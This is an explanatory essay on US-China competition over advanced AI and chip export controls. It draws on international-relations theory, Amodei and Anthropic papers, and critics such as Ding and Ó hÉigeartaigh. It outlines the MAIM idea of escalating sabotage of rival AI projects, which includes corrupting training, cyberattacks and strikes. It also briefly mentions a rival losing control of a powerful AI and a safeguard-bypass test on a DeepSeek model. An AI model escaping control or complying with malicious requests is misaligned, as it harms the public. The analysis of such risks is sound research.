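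Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power create the danger of war. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Two states share something worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. War destroys 10 percent of the value, and the winner keeps the rest for both periods. The declining state has a 0.8 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.3 tomorrow.

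- If it fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44.
- If it stays at peace, the most it can get today is everything, or 1. Tomorrow the rising state needs to give it only what it could win by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The total is 1.27.

So the declining state fights, although both states would do better if it received 1.5 of the total and the rising state received 0.5. War would leave the rising state with an expected 0.36. But the declining state would have to receive 0.5 of its share tomorrow, when the rising state would have no reason to hand over more than 0.27. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, it could expect 0.54 tomorrow and 1.54 in all, and it would keep the peace.

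Powell also considers bargains over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. Such a concession makes the other side stronger, which lets it demand more next time. Selling advanced chips to a rival could have the same effect, unlike selling it soybeans, because the rival can use the chips to build models that strengthen its position.

However, the history of the 1930s doesn't support ignoring intent. According to Powell, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy Hitler, whose ambitions were uncertain. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly confident that they could not accept what he wanted. They changed policy because they had learned more about his aims. Supporters of planning against capability can reply that the British learned this late, after the concessions had given Germany a good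 deal of power.

### A lead that might not be recoverable

This reasoning is strongest when power shifts quickly and the loser cannot recover. Many people in Washington expect advanced AI to cause such a shift. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote while at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says strategic planners believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty."

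In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explain how a lead in AI could keep growing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the US military. They imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which its owner copies 10,000 times. The copies design better AI, which then does the next round of research. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, the owner would get a decade of development in a year, and a rival that started a year behind could soon be many years behind.

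They also describe how such a lead might become military dominance. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or produce a cyberweapon that disables its infrastructure all at once. The authors don't estimate how likely either is. But if either happened, the losing country couldn't correct its mistake by rearming, as it could after falling behind in ships.

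Smith and Burack (2025) apply this view to chips in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They say that the chip controls were meant to prolong an American advantage during a critical period of AI development, not to work perfectly or forever. On this argument, even a delay of a year or two could be valuable if it came at the right time. The argument is weaker if there is no critical period, or if nobody can tell when it will be.

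### The difficulty of counting AI capability

Mearsheimer says that governments can see and count military capabilities but cannot verify intentions. That difference is the main reason for judging rivals by their capabilities, but it is less clear for AI than for ships.

A CSIS paper projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. American chips were also better on average, so the gap in computing power was larger than three to one. Harithas argues that these totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. He thought China could already assemble the 100,000 or so chips used in the largest American clusters at the time. He expected this to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions.

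China also has reasons to hide its AI capabilities. Harithas suggests that it could disguise large data centers among aluminum smelters or other industries that use a lot of electricity, and that the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. A more efficient training method would be even harder to detect, because it would improve China's capabilities without requiring more chips.

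Governments misjudged capability long before AI. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have worked because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining Japan's war plans would have made those plans less likely to succeed.

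Even with these problems, capability is easier to judge than intent. An analyst can count imported chips and look for new power lines, and misjudging capability by a year or two is a smaller error than misjudging whether a government is hostile. But a government that relies on capability still has to guess, and if it plans for the worst case, it may respond to a Chinese lead that doesn't exist.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

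If neither side can trust the other with a decisive lead, each may try to stop the other from getting one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

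The paper describes increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training process or make chips fail more often, and after that openly attack the data center or its power supply with cyberweapons. Missile strikes on data centers would come next, followed by wider hostilities, though the paper describes strikes as probably unnecessary.

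Their reasoning resembles Crowe's. A rival that builds a very powerful AI could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. A government therefore has reason to stop the rival's project without knowing which will happen or what the rival intends. The same reasoning applies to American projects. They argue against a US government crash program to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

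"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to constrain the *intent* of major powers, which would still have the means to build advanced AI but would decide that a bid for dominance wasn't worth it. For terrorists and small pariah states, which it describes as less predictable, the paper recommends limiting *capabilities* by tracking chips and protecting model weights.

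In Powell's terms, the threat of sabotage might prevent a war by preventing the shift in power. But that depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that when a state can see a rival's military investments, the threat of attack deters the rival from making them. When it can't, the rival may be tempted to build in secret, and the state may strike on suspicion alone. AI seems closer to the second case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons have cited the difficulty of detecting AI as one difference. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem and propose inspections, agreed limits on escalation, and building data centers far from cities. Governments would need to cooperate closely on these measures, which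 is hard while they are threatening to sabotage each other.

Analysts disagree about how likely an attack is. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's reasoning and finds a significant risk of war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If so, the first country to get AGI becomes more dangerous to those close behind it, and MAIM, which focuses on stopping the leader, doesn't address the greater risk.

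Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a less aggressive way to prepare for a rival's AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the United States more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Like Crowe, they would prepare for what a rival might be able to do without trying to remove that capability.

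### China's reasons to fear the United States

Every step of Mearsheimer's argument applies equally well to how China should judge the United States, as he acknowledges. In *The Gathering Storm*, he notes that the United States accounted for 43 percent of the world's military spending in 2009, that it had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended, and that every president in that period had promised to keep it the world's leading power. Chinese leaders could not know who would run American policy later. On this reasoning, they should build up their forces whatever Washington tells them, and now they should build their own chips as well.

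Defenders can accept this, because the theory is about how states survive and leaves open which of them deserve to. An American official may reasonably want the United States to be the stronger country while understanding why a Chinese official wants the reverse. But if any Chinese government would seek advanced AI and independence from American suppliers, the current government's pursuit of them is no evidence that it is unusually hostile. American officials who plan on the basis of capability therefore can't cite China's AI program as proof of aggressive aims.

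### The problem of allies

France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy many American cities, but officials in Washington spend little time worrying about it. If capability were all that mattered, the United States would also have to plan against its allies.

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against the most threatening country, which may not be the most powerful. He held that threat depends on a country's overall power, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive other governments believe it to be. Walt examined the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat explained them better than power alone. Under his theory, France poses little threat to the United States despite its missiles, because Americans don't think it wants to use them against their country.

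Mearsheimer can explain some of this without mentioning aims. France is too small to dominate Europe, and he thinks oceans make it very hard for any country to project power globally. The argument about size also applies to AI, since no American ally is close to the United States or China in building frontier models. The argument about oceans mostly doesn't apply, because distance gives little protection against a cyberattack.

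Defenders of this view can also point out that Washington has sometimes restricted its friends. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it protected, to stop working on nuclear weapons. It did not think either country planned to attack the United States, but the weapons would have outlasted the governments that built them. By the same reasoning, a government could choose its partners by their perceived aims and still deny even friendly countries something it could never take back. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule came fairly close to this for chips, since it limited many countries that had no quarrel with the United States, though partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

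## The view that the Chinese government's aims are the danger

American officials worry less about French missiles than Chinese ones because they think they know what France wants. Many supporters of chip controls reason the same way about AI. They see a thousand advanced chips in Paris as an ordinary business investment, but believe the same chips in Shanghai could strengthen a government that jails its critics and threatens Taiwan, whatever the buyer intends.

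### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei states the view most fully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude and competes with Chinese developers.

Amodei argues that dictators today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, since people sometimes refuse. Sufficiently powerful AI could do the work of soldiers, censors and informers without refusing. It could fly swarms of armed drones, or read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government. It could also tailor propaganda to each citizen and advise leaders on strategy. If only one country's military had such AI, Amodei thinks other countries could hardly defend themselves, and the result might be a worldwide dictatorship.

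He then asks who might do this. He worries most about those with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression, and ranks them by how serious a danger each poses.

| Rank | Actor | Reason for concern | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CCP | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already using AI surveillance, including against Uyghurs | Very little, since Chinese citizens have no say in what it does |
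| 2 | Democracies with advanced AI | They could turn AI weapons and surveillance on their own citizens | Legal safeguards and norms, some of which are eroding |
| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centers | They could seize the data centers and the AI running there | They don't develop frontier models |
| 4 | AI companies | They control models and data centers, and can influence millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

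Amodei writes that he singles out China because it is the country that most combines AI skill, autocracy and high-tech surveillance, not out of animus, and he expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the result. His concern is with the Chinese government, which can give orders to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. He had written a year earlier that he did not see the people at DeepSeek as adversaries but still wanted export controls, NBC DFW reported.

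Two of Amodei's three criteria measure power, and the United States has at least as much of that as China. China therefore ranks first because of its government's form and record. Suppose, with invented scores, that the United States has a capability of 1.0 and China 0.8, and that the chance of badly abusing a lead is 0.1 for the American government and 0.4 for the Chinese. Singer's formula multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.10 for the United States and 0.32 for China. But if American safeguards weakened enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.35, the United States would rank first. Amodei gives no such numbers, but his ranking depends on his opinion of the American government as well as the Chinese one.

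His recommendations follow the ranking. He argues that the United States and its allies should sell the CCP no chips, chipmaking tools or data centers, especially in the next several years, when he expects powerful AI to arrive. Democracies should arm themselves with AI, but should never use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He would allow autonomous weapons, but only with great caution, because he fears a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

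Amodei would not be satisfied with a balance of power either. Even if several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each autocracy could still repress its own population, perhaps permanently. So part of his argument would apply even if China never threatened another country.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) uses similar premises to argue for a larger American lead. Anthropic first claims that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere. If so, it matters a great deal whether the CCP is the first to build it.

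Anthropic's evidence about the CCP is mostly the party's existing conduct. It says the party uses AI to censor speech, enforce harsh policies on ethnic minorities, and hack companies and government agencies. In Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Anthropic also says Chinese exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

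The next premise is military. Chinese strategists hope AI will help the PLA catch up with the American military and then surpass it, and the PLA already buys commercial models. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years." Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mostly did so through communication, transport and logistics. He adds that Anthropic's source for the claim discusses how quickly weapons developers work in Ukraine. Ding's history is good evidence that organizations change slowly, but it is weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because a hacking unit can start using a better model without the rest of the military having to retrain.

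Anthropic gives an example from cybersecurity. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it. Ding grants that this argument has some validity, because China regulates how companies report vulnerabilities. But he cites a study that found the regulation unclear about who must report flaws and how serious a flaw must be to require a report.

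Anthropic also argues that a close race would push both countries' developers to skip safety work, and that a clear lead would give them time for it. Its last premise is that Chinese developers have the talent to catch up but too little compute. It says they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs.

The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has closed these routes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with "at least several months" when Anthropic wrote the paper. Democracies would use that time to repair their software, set international rules and sell AI to most of the world. The lead would also attract allies and give Washington more leverage over Beijing.

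In the second version, Washington has left the routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The CCP uses them across the economy and the military faster than the United States uses its own. PLA hackers have gained access to infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centers have won a large share of poorer markets. Ding doubts that China would adopt AI faster, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

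The CCP has the same aims in both scenarios and differs only in capability. The paper therefore takes hostile intent as given, and the question it addresses is how much power such a government should have. Neither scenario includes a democracy that abuses its lead, although Amodei ranked that danger second. Ding calls the two scenarios a false choice. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* made a similar complaint about an earlier Amodei essay, in which export controls determined whether the world would have one leading power or two.

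A lead of one or two years also ends, unless it keeps growing. If it ended in 2030, the same Chinese government would then have the capability that Anthropic feared it would have in 2028. The delay would be worth having if democracies used it to secure their networks or reach lasting agreements, but worth much less if they only built the next model.

Anthropic wants tighter controls and more enforcement against smuggling, foreign data centers and sales of chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against distillation, including a law making clear that distillation is illegal, and it wants the government to promote American AI abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since addressed the foreign data centers.

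### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic would profit from all of these policies. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, many of which charge less, and limits on distillation protect its product. Promoting American AI abroad would also enlarge its market. The company also has a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

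Critics in both countries have pointed this out. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026), an article from the state-run Global Times, attributes Amodei's proposals to worry about competition, though the Chinese government has its own interest in that explanation. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei has denied that Anthropic lobbied to ban open-weight models.

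In September 2025 the company also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as its head of national security told the Senate (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). That presumably cost Anthropic sales, but neither this step nor Amodei's decision to list AI companies as a danger removes the conflict of interest. Readers have most reason to discount the claims that rest on Anthropic's own judgment, such as how soon transformative AI will arrive. They can check its claims about Xinjiang against many other sources.

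Chhabra also made a broader claim about Chinese aims than Amodei's essay does, telling senators that the CCP does not want coexistence with the United States and seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. His evidence was mainly economic, including a Chinese strategy of relying less on foreign suppliers while making foreigners rely more on China. A government seeking domination could adopt that strategy, but so could one that fears being cut off, and Washington has given Beijing grounds for that fear.

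### The case from outside the industry

People without an AI company to protect make much the same argument. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Beijing. In his January 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) compared selling China the H200 to selling it the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He said the chips would improve China's nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, drones and biological warfare, among other things. He saw the question as whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" would lead in nearly every technology.

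Pottinger says much less than Amodei about repression inside China, and he does not discuss abuses by democracies. His argument rests on military rivalry, so it would still hold if Beijing relaxed censorship but kept its military plans. The submarine comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because a submarine's propulsion system has one buyer and one purpose, while most H200s in China would probably run shopping sites, chatbots and other civilian services. To defend the comparison, Pottinger would have to argue that the PLA can get access to those chips or to the models that companies train on them.

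FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues more narrowly that controls can keep American technology away from "high-risk users" such as the PLA. At the same hearing as Pottinger, Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, argued for denying advanced compute to "foreign adversaries" and pointed out that he had copied the sentence from the Trump administration. The word "adversaries" implies a judgment about intent, which neither the administration nor Cass defended in that sentence.

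### Repression, coercion and carelessness

Arguments of this kind often combine three claims about China. They need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government would use advanced chips to repress its own people | A record of AI surveillance, and signs that more compute makes it worse | Surveillance that works about as well on older chips |
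| It would use AI to coerce other countries | Territorial demands, military plans, uses of force, preparations for sabotage | Restraint in disputes where it already has the upper hand |
| Its developers would build AI less safely | Identical tests of Chinese and American models of similar ability, and inspections of how developers work | Similar results, or better ones in China |

The evidence is strongest on repression, at least for the Chinese government's willingness to use AI for it. It is less clear how much advanced chips would help. Security agencies in Xinjiang built their surveillance system before today's frontier models existed, and facial recognition needs far less compute than those models do. But the surveillance Amodei fears, in which AI reads and interprets a whole population's conversations, would take enormous amounts of compute. Chip controls could plausibly delay that,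 though they would do little about the cameras already in place.

Evidence that the Chinese government aims to coerce other countries has to concern its conduct toward them, and a prison camp in Xinjiang is at best indirect evidence. Even good evidence of hostile aims would not show that a better model provides a usable military advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says Amodei has asserted more than demonstrated that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how large the lead would have to be, and why it would outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

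Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which used a common method for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That is a large difference, but it measures how easily a user could misuse the model, not whether its developer could lose control of it. The publication figures measure openness, and a developer might run tests without publishing them. Carelessness is also not evidence of hostile intent, since a careless company in Canada would be dangerous for the same reasons.

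The claims also support different policies. A government worried mainly about repression could blacklist the companies that supply it, as Washington already does through the Entity List. If it worried more about carelessness, it might share testing methods with Chinese developers, since their accidents could harm everyone. The fear of coercion most strongly supports withholding chips from a whole country, because a government could turn almost any large data center to military use.

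### Does repression at home mean danger abroad?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects that being authoritarian is an internal trait. A government can treat its own people terribly without threatening anyone else, so Americans assessing a threat should ask whether a country is aggressive. The magazine argues that the United States is more aggressive than China, citing the wars after September 11, the seizure of Venezuela's president and Trump's threats to take Greenland. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam.

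The objection works against anyone who treats repression at home as proof of ambitions abroad. Defenders of the controls can reply with evidence of China's conduct abroad, starting with its hacking. Much of this is espionage, which the United States also practices on a large scale. But in 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group had gained access to the networks of power, water and transport operators, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies this. If the agencies are right, this access is much better evidence of coercive plans than stolen documents are, though a state might also prepare such attacks only to deter a stronger opponent.

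Taiwan is the clearest case. Beijing claims the island, though the Communist government has never ruled it, and has passed a law authorizing force to prevent its independence. Chinese officials call this an internal matter, but most of Taiwan's people do not want Beijing to rule them, and the United States might fight to defend them. AI that improved Chinese targeting or cyberattacks could make an invasion more likely to succeed. That risk is a reason to keep military AI from the Chinese armed forces. But showing that Beijing wants to dominate the world would take evidence of aims beyond the territory it already claims.

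Exported surveillance tools are weaker evidence. The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, whom Ding quotes, doubt that Chinese technology makes governments more repressive unless they have already embraced authoritarianism. Their doubt does not fully answer Anthropic's claim that the exports help existing autocrats. But selling cameras to a willing dictator is different from coercing another country, and Chinese companies may do it mainly for the money.

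Repression at home may also affect conduct abroad indirectly. A leader who faces no free press, opposition party or independent court can start a war with less risk of being stopped. Amodei's point about enforcers could apply here, because a leader with an army of drones would not need soldiers who were willing to invade. This makes autocracy relevant to foreign policy, although a leader who is freer to attack would still need a reason to.

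### Form of government as a stand-in for intent

Nobody can observe intent directly, so supporters of this view often judge it by a country's form of government. This is practical because outsiders can see whether a country holds free elections, and the answer usually changes slowly. A government's treatment of citizens who cannot resist may also suggest how it would treat foreigners in the same position.

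The substitute makes mistakes in both directions. Denmark is a democracy and an American ally, but in 2026 the US government was threatening to take Danish territory. Some autocracies have no quarrel with the United States and might use American chips only for harmless purposes such as banking. Washington doesn't use this test consistently either. Its November 2026 rule put extra limits on chips for Brazil and Indonesia because of the risk of diversion, although both countries elect their governments.

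Foreigners can apply the same suspicion to Americans. In September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He was judging Anthropic by what he thought it would do with power, much as Anthropic judges the CCP.

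Amodei answers that democracies are dangerous too, but have better means of correcting themselves. Voters can remove a government, courts can block it, and journalists can expose it. He wants new laws to strengthen these limits because AI could let a few officials get around them. His answer is reasonable for abuses at home, where the victims can vote, but weaker for people abroad. Venezuelans cannot vote in American elections, and Americans have often reelected presidents who started wars. Elections also take time, so they would offer little protection if a government could gain a permanent advantage within months.

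If a country is judged by its form of government, Beijing also could do little to earn better treatment. Even if it signed an agreement on AI weapons and kept it, the CCP would still be an authoritarian party. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should keep restricting chips because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what such cooperation would look like from Beijing's side.

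Anthropic argued in May that talks on AI safety go best when the United States is far ahead. China might offer more if it had less hope of catching up. But FDD, which supports the controls, says Xi's drive for technological self-reliance is long-standing doctrine that predates the controls. A government with that priority might respond to a large American lead by investing more in its own chips and putting off talks until it had caught up.

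## The view that rivalry creates the hostility it fears

A third group of analysts thinks that the United States and China, through their own policies, each partly create the aims they fear in the other. On this view, two governments that mainly want to be safe can frighten each other into a contest that neither wanted.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that a householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming an honest neighbor, but many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. For example, before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. British officials often overlooked this when they complained about Germany's new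 fleet.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is worse when leaders don't understand it. A government that is sure of its good intentions may assume everyone else can see them, and so take any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on guilty people who flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, any Soviet alarm about NATO proved the Soviet Union was aggressive. An American official would make the same mistake by treating Beijing's protests about chip controls as proof that it wants the chips for war.

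Mistaking an aggressive state for a defensive one can be worse than the reverse. Jervis thinks British leaders misjudged Hitler partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. The theory also doesn't fit every long rivalry. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### Jervis's four situations

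The severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Jervis suggests asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The answer affects arms races. He also asks whether either side would gain by striking first with the forces it already has, because that affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

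The other factor is distinguishability, by which Jervis means whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. During the Cold War, land-based missiles could destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so a large stock of them might be meant for retaliation or for a first strike. Submarine missiles were little use against other submarines, so either side could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

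Together these give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell attacking forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. | A milder security dilemma. Both sides can often feel safe with roughly equal forces. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can buy defenses and watch for warning signs. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states don't need attacking forces, and aggressors give themselves away by building them. |

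Leaders act on their beliefs about weapons, which can be wrong. In 1914 European governments thought attackers had a large advantage, so each felt pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

### Where AI falls

AI seems to belong in the top row, because outsiders find its civilian and military uses hard to tell apart. Even defensive work can help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which people can use to repair a program or to break into it.

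It is less clear whether AI favors attack or defense. The same report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the direction on the battlefield "genuinely unsettled" and points out that cheap drones and widespread sensors in Ukraine have made massed armored assaults lead to ruinous losses. In cybersecurity, the advantage may go to whoever first gets a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview.

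AI may therefore favor attackers in one kind of conflict and defenders in another, so a government with secure borders would still feel threatened if its power grid were vulnerable.

Some of the competition may involve no security dilemma. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, although it could include a race in military AI. For example, a better Chinese translation app does not make Americans less safe, though the chips that run it could also have military uses.

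### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows when fear alone is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. The payoffs below are invented and are the same for both countries.

| A country's own choice | If its rival shows restraint | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
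| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, so neither is hostile in any ordinary sense. But restraint is risky, because a country that holds back alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoffs are:

restraint = 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be above two-thirds.

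Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Washington will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3.0 and racing 2.75, so Beijing holds back too. If a new chip rule lowers Beijing's estimate to 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Beijing races. Washington sees this, becomes more suspicious, and races as well. Each country ends up with 2 instead of 4, although neither has changed what it wants.

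If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is larger than 4*p* for every value of *p*. Reassurance then makes no difference, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race to get 5 instead of 4.

| Payoff for racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to be better |
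|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 67% |
| 3.5 | More than 80% |
| 3.9 | More than 95% |
| 4 or above | Restraint is never better |

A government's estimate of its rival's intent can change its decision only if that government values leading alone less than mutual restraint. If China's leaders valued leading alone at 5, they would race whatever Washington did. An American government that thought this at least one-third likely should race, even if it would prefer mutual restraint. Arguments about the CCP's aims are partly about whether that probability is at least one-third.

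The threshold also depends on how badly a country would suffer if it held back alone. If the payoff from holding back alone rose from 0 to 1, restraint would be the better choice once the rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back too, instead of 67 percent. Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattack could therefore make restraint more attractive, even if Washington learned nothing new about Beijing.

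Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible, even when breaking it brings a tempting payoff like 5, if the two sides play indefinitely. Suppose a country that breaks a mutual restraint gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival never trusts it again. Continued restraint would give it 4 in every round. Restraint is then the better choice if the country values each round more than a third as much as the one before. This assumes each side can see what the other did, and that there will be later rounds.

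A decisive lead in AI might mean that there are none. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call belief in such a lead the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Anyone who accepts it and expects to keep control of the AI is likely to put the payoff for racing alone well above 4.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to AGI began as a largely American narrative. He has called the idea of a race toward a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it true. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that a lead in AI could become permanent at some point. But he objects to treating China as if it were already racing for that lead, when its government's published plans mostly concern using AI throughout the economy.

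In 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu and two colleagues traced how American technology companies had promoted the idea of an AI race. Liu describes their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears grew in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

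Other companies cited China to argue for other policies. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and Palantir cited China when they called for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a proposed AI safety law would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

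The campaign has also reached social media. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

The companies' motives explain why they repeat the claim but don't show that it is false. Liu acknowledges that some of its supporters sincerely believe it. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to restrict chips and Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them, so the race story can't explain the chip controls by itself. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for work at two of the think tanks that she says helped shape Biden's China policy.

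Talk of a race can still narrow what officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author weighed what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build one. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

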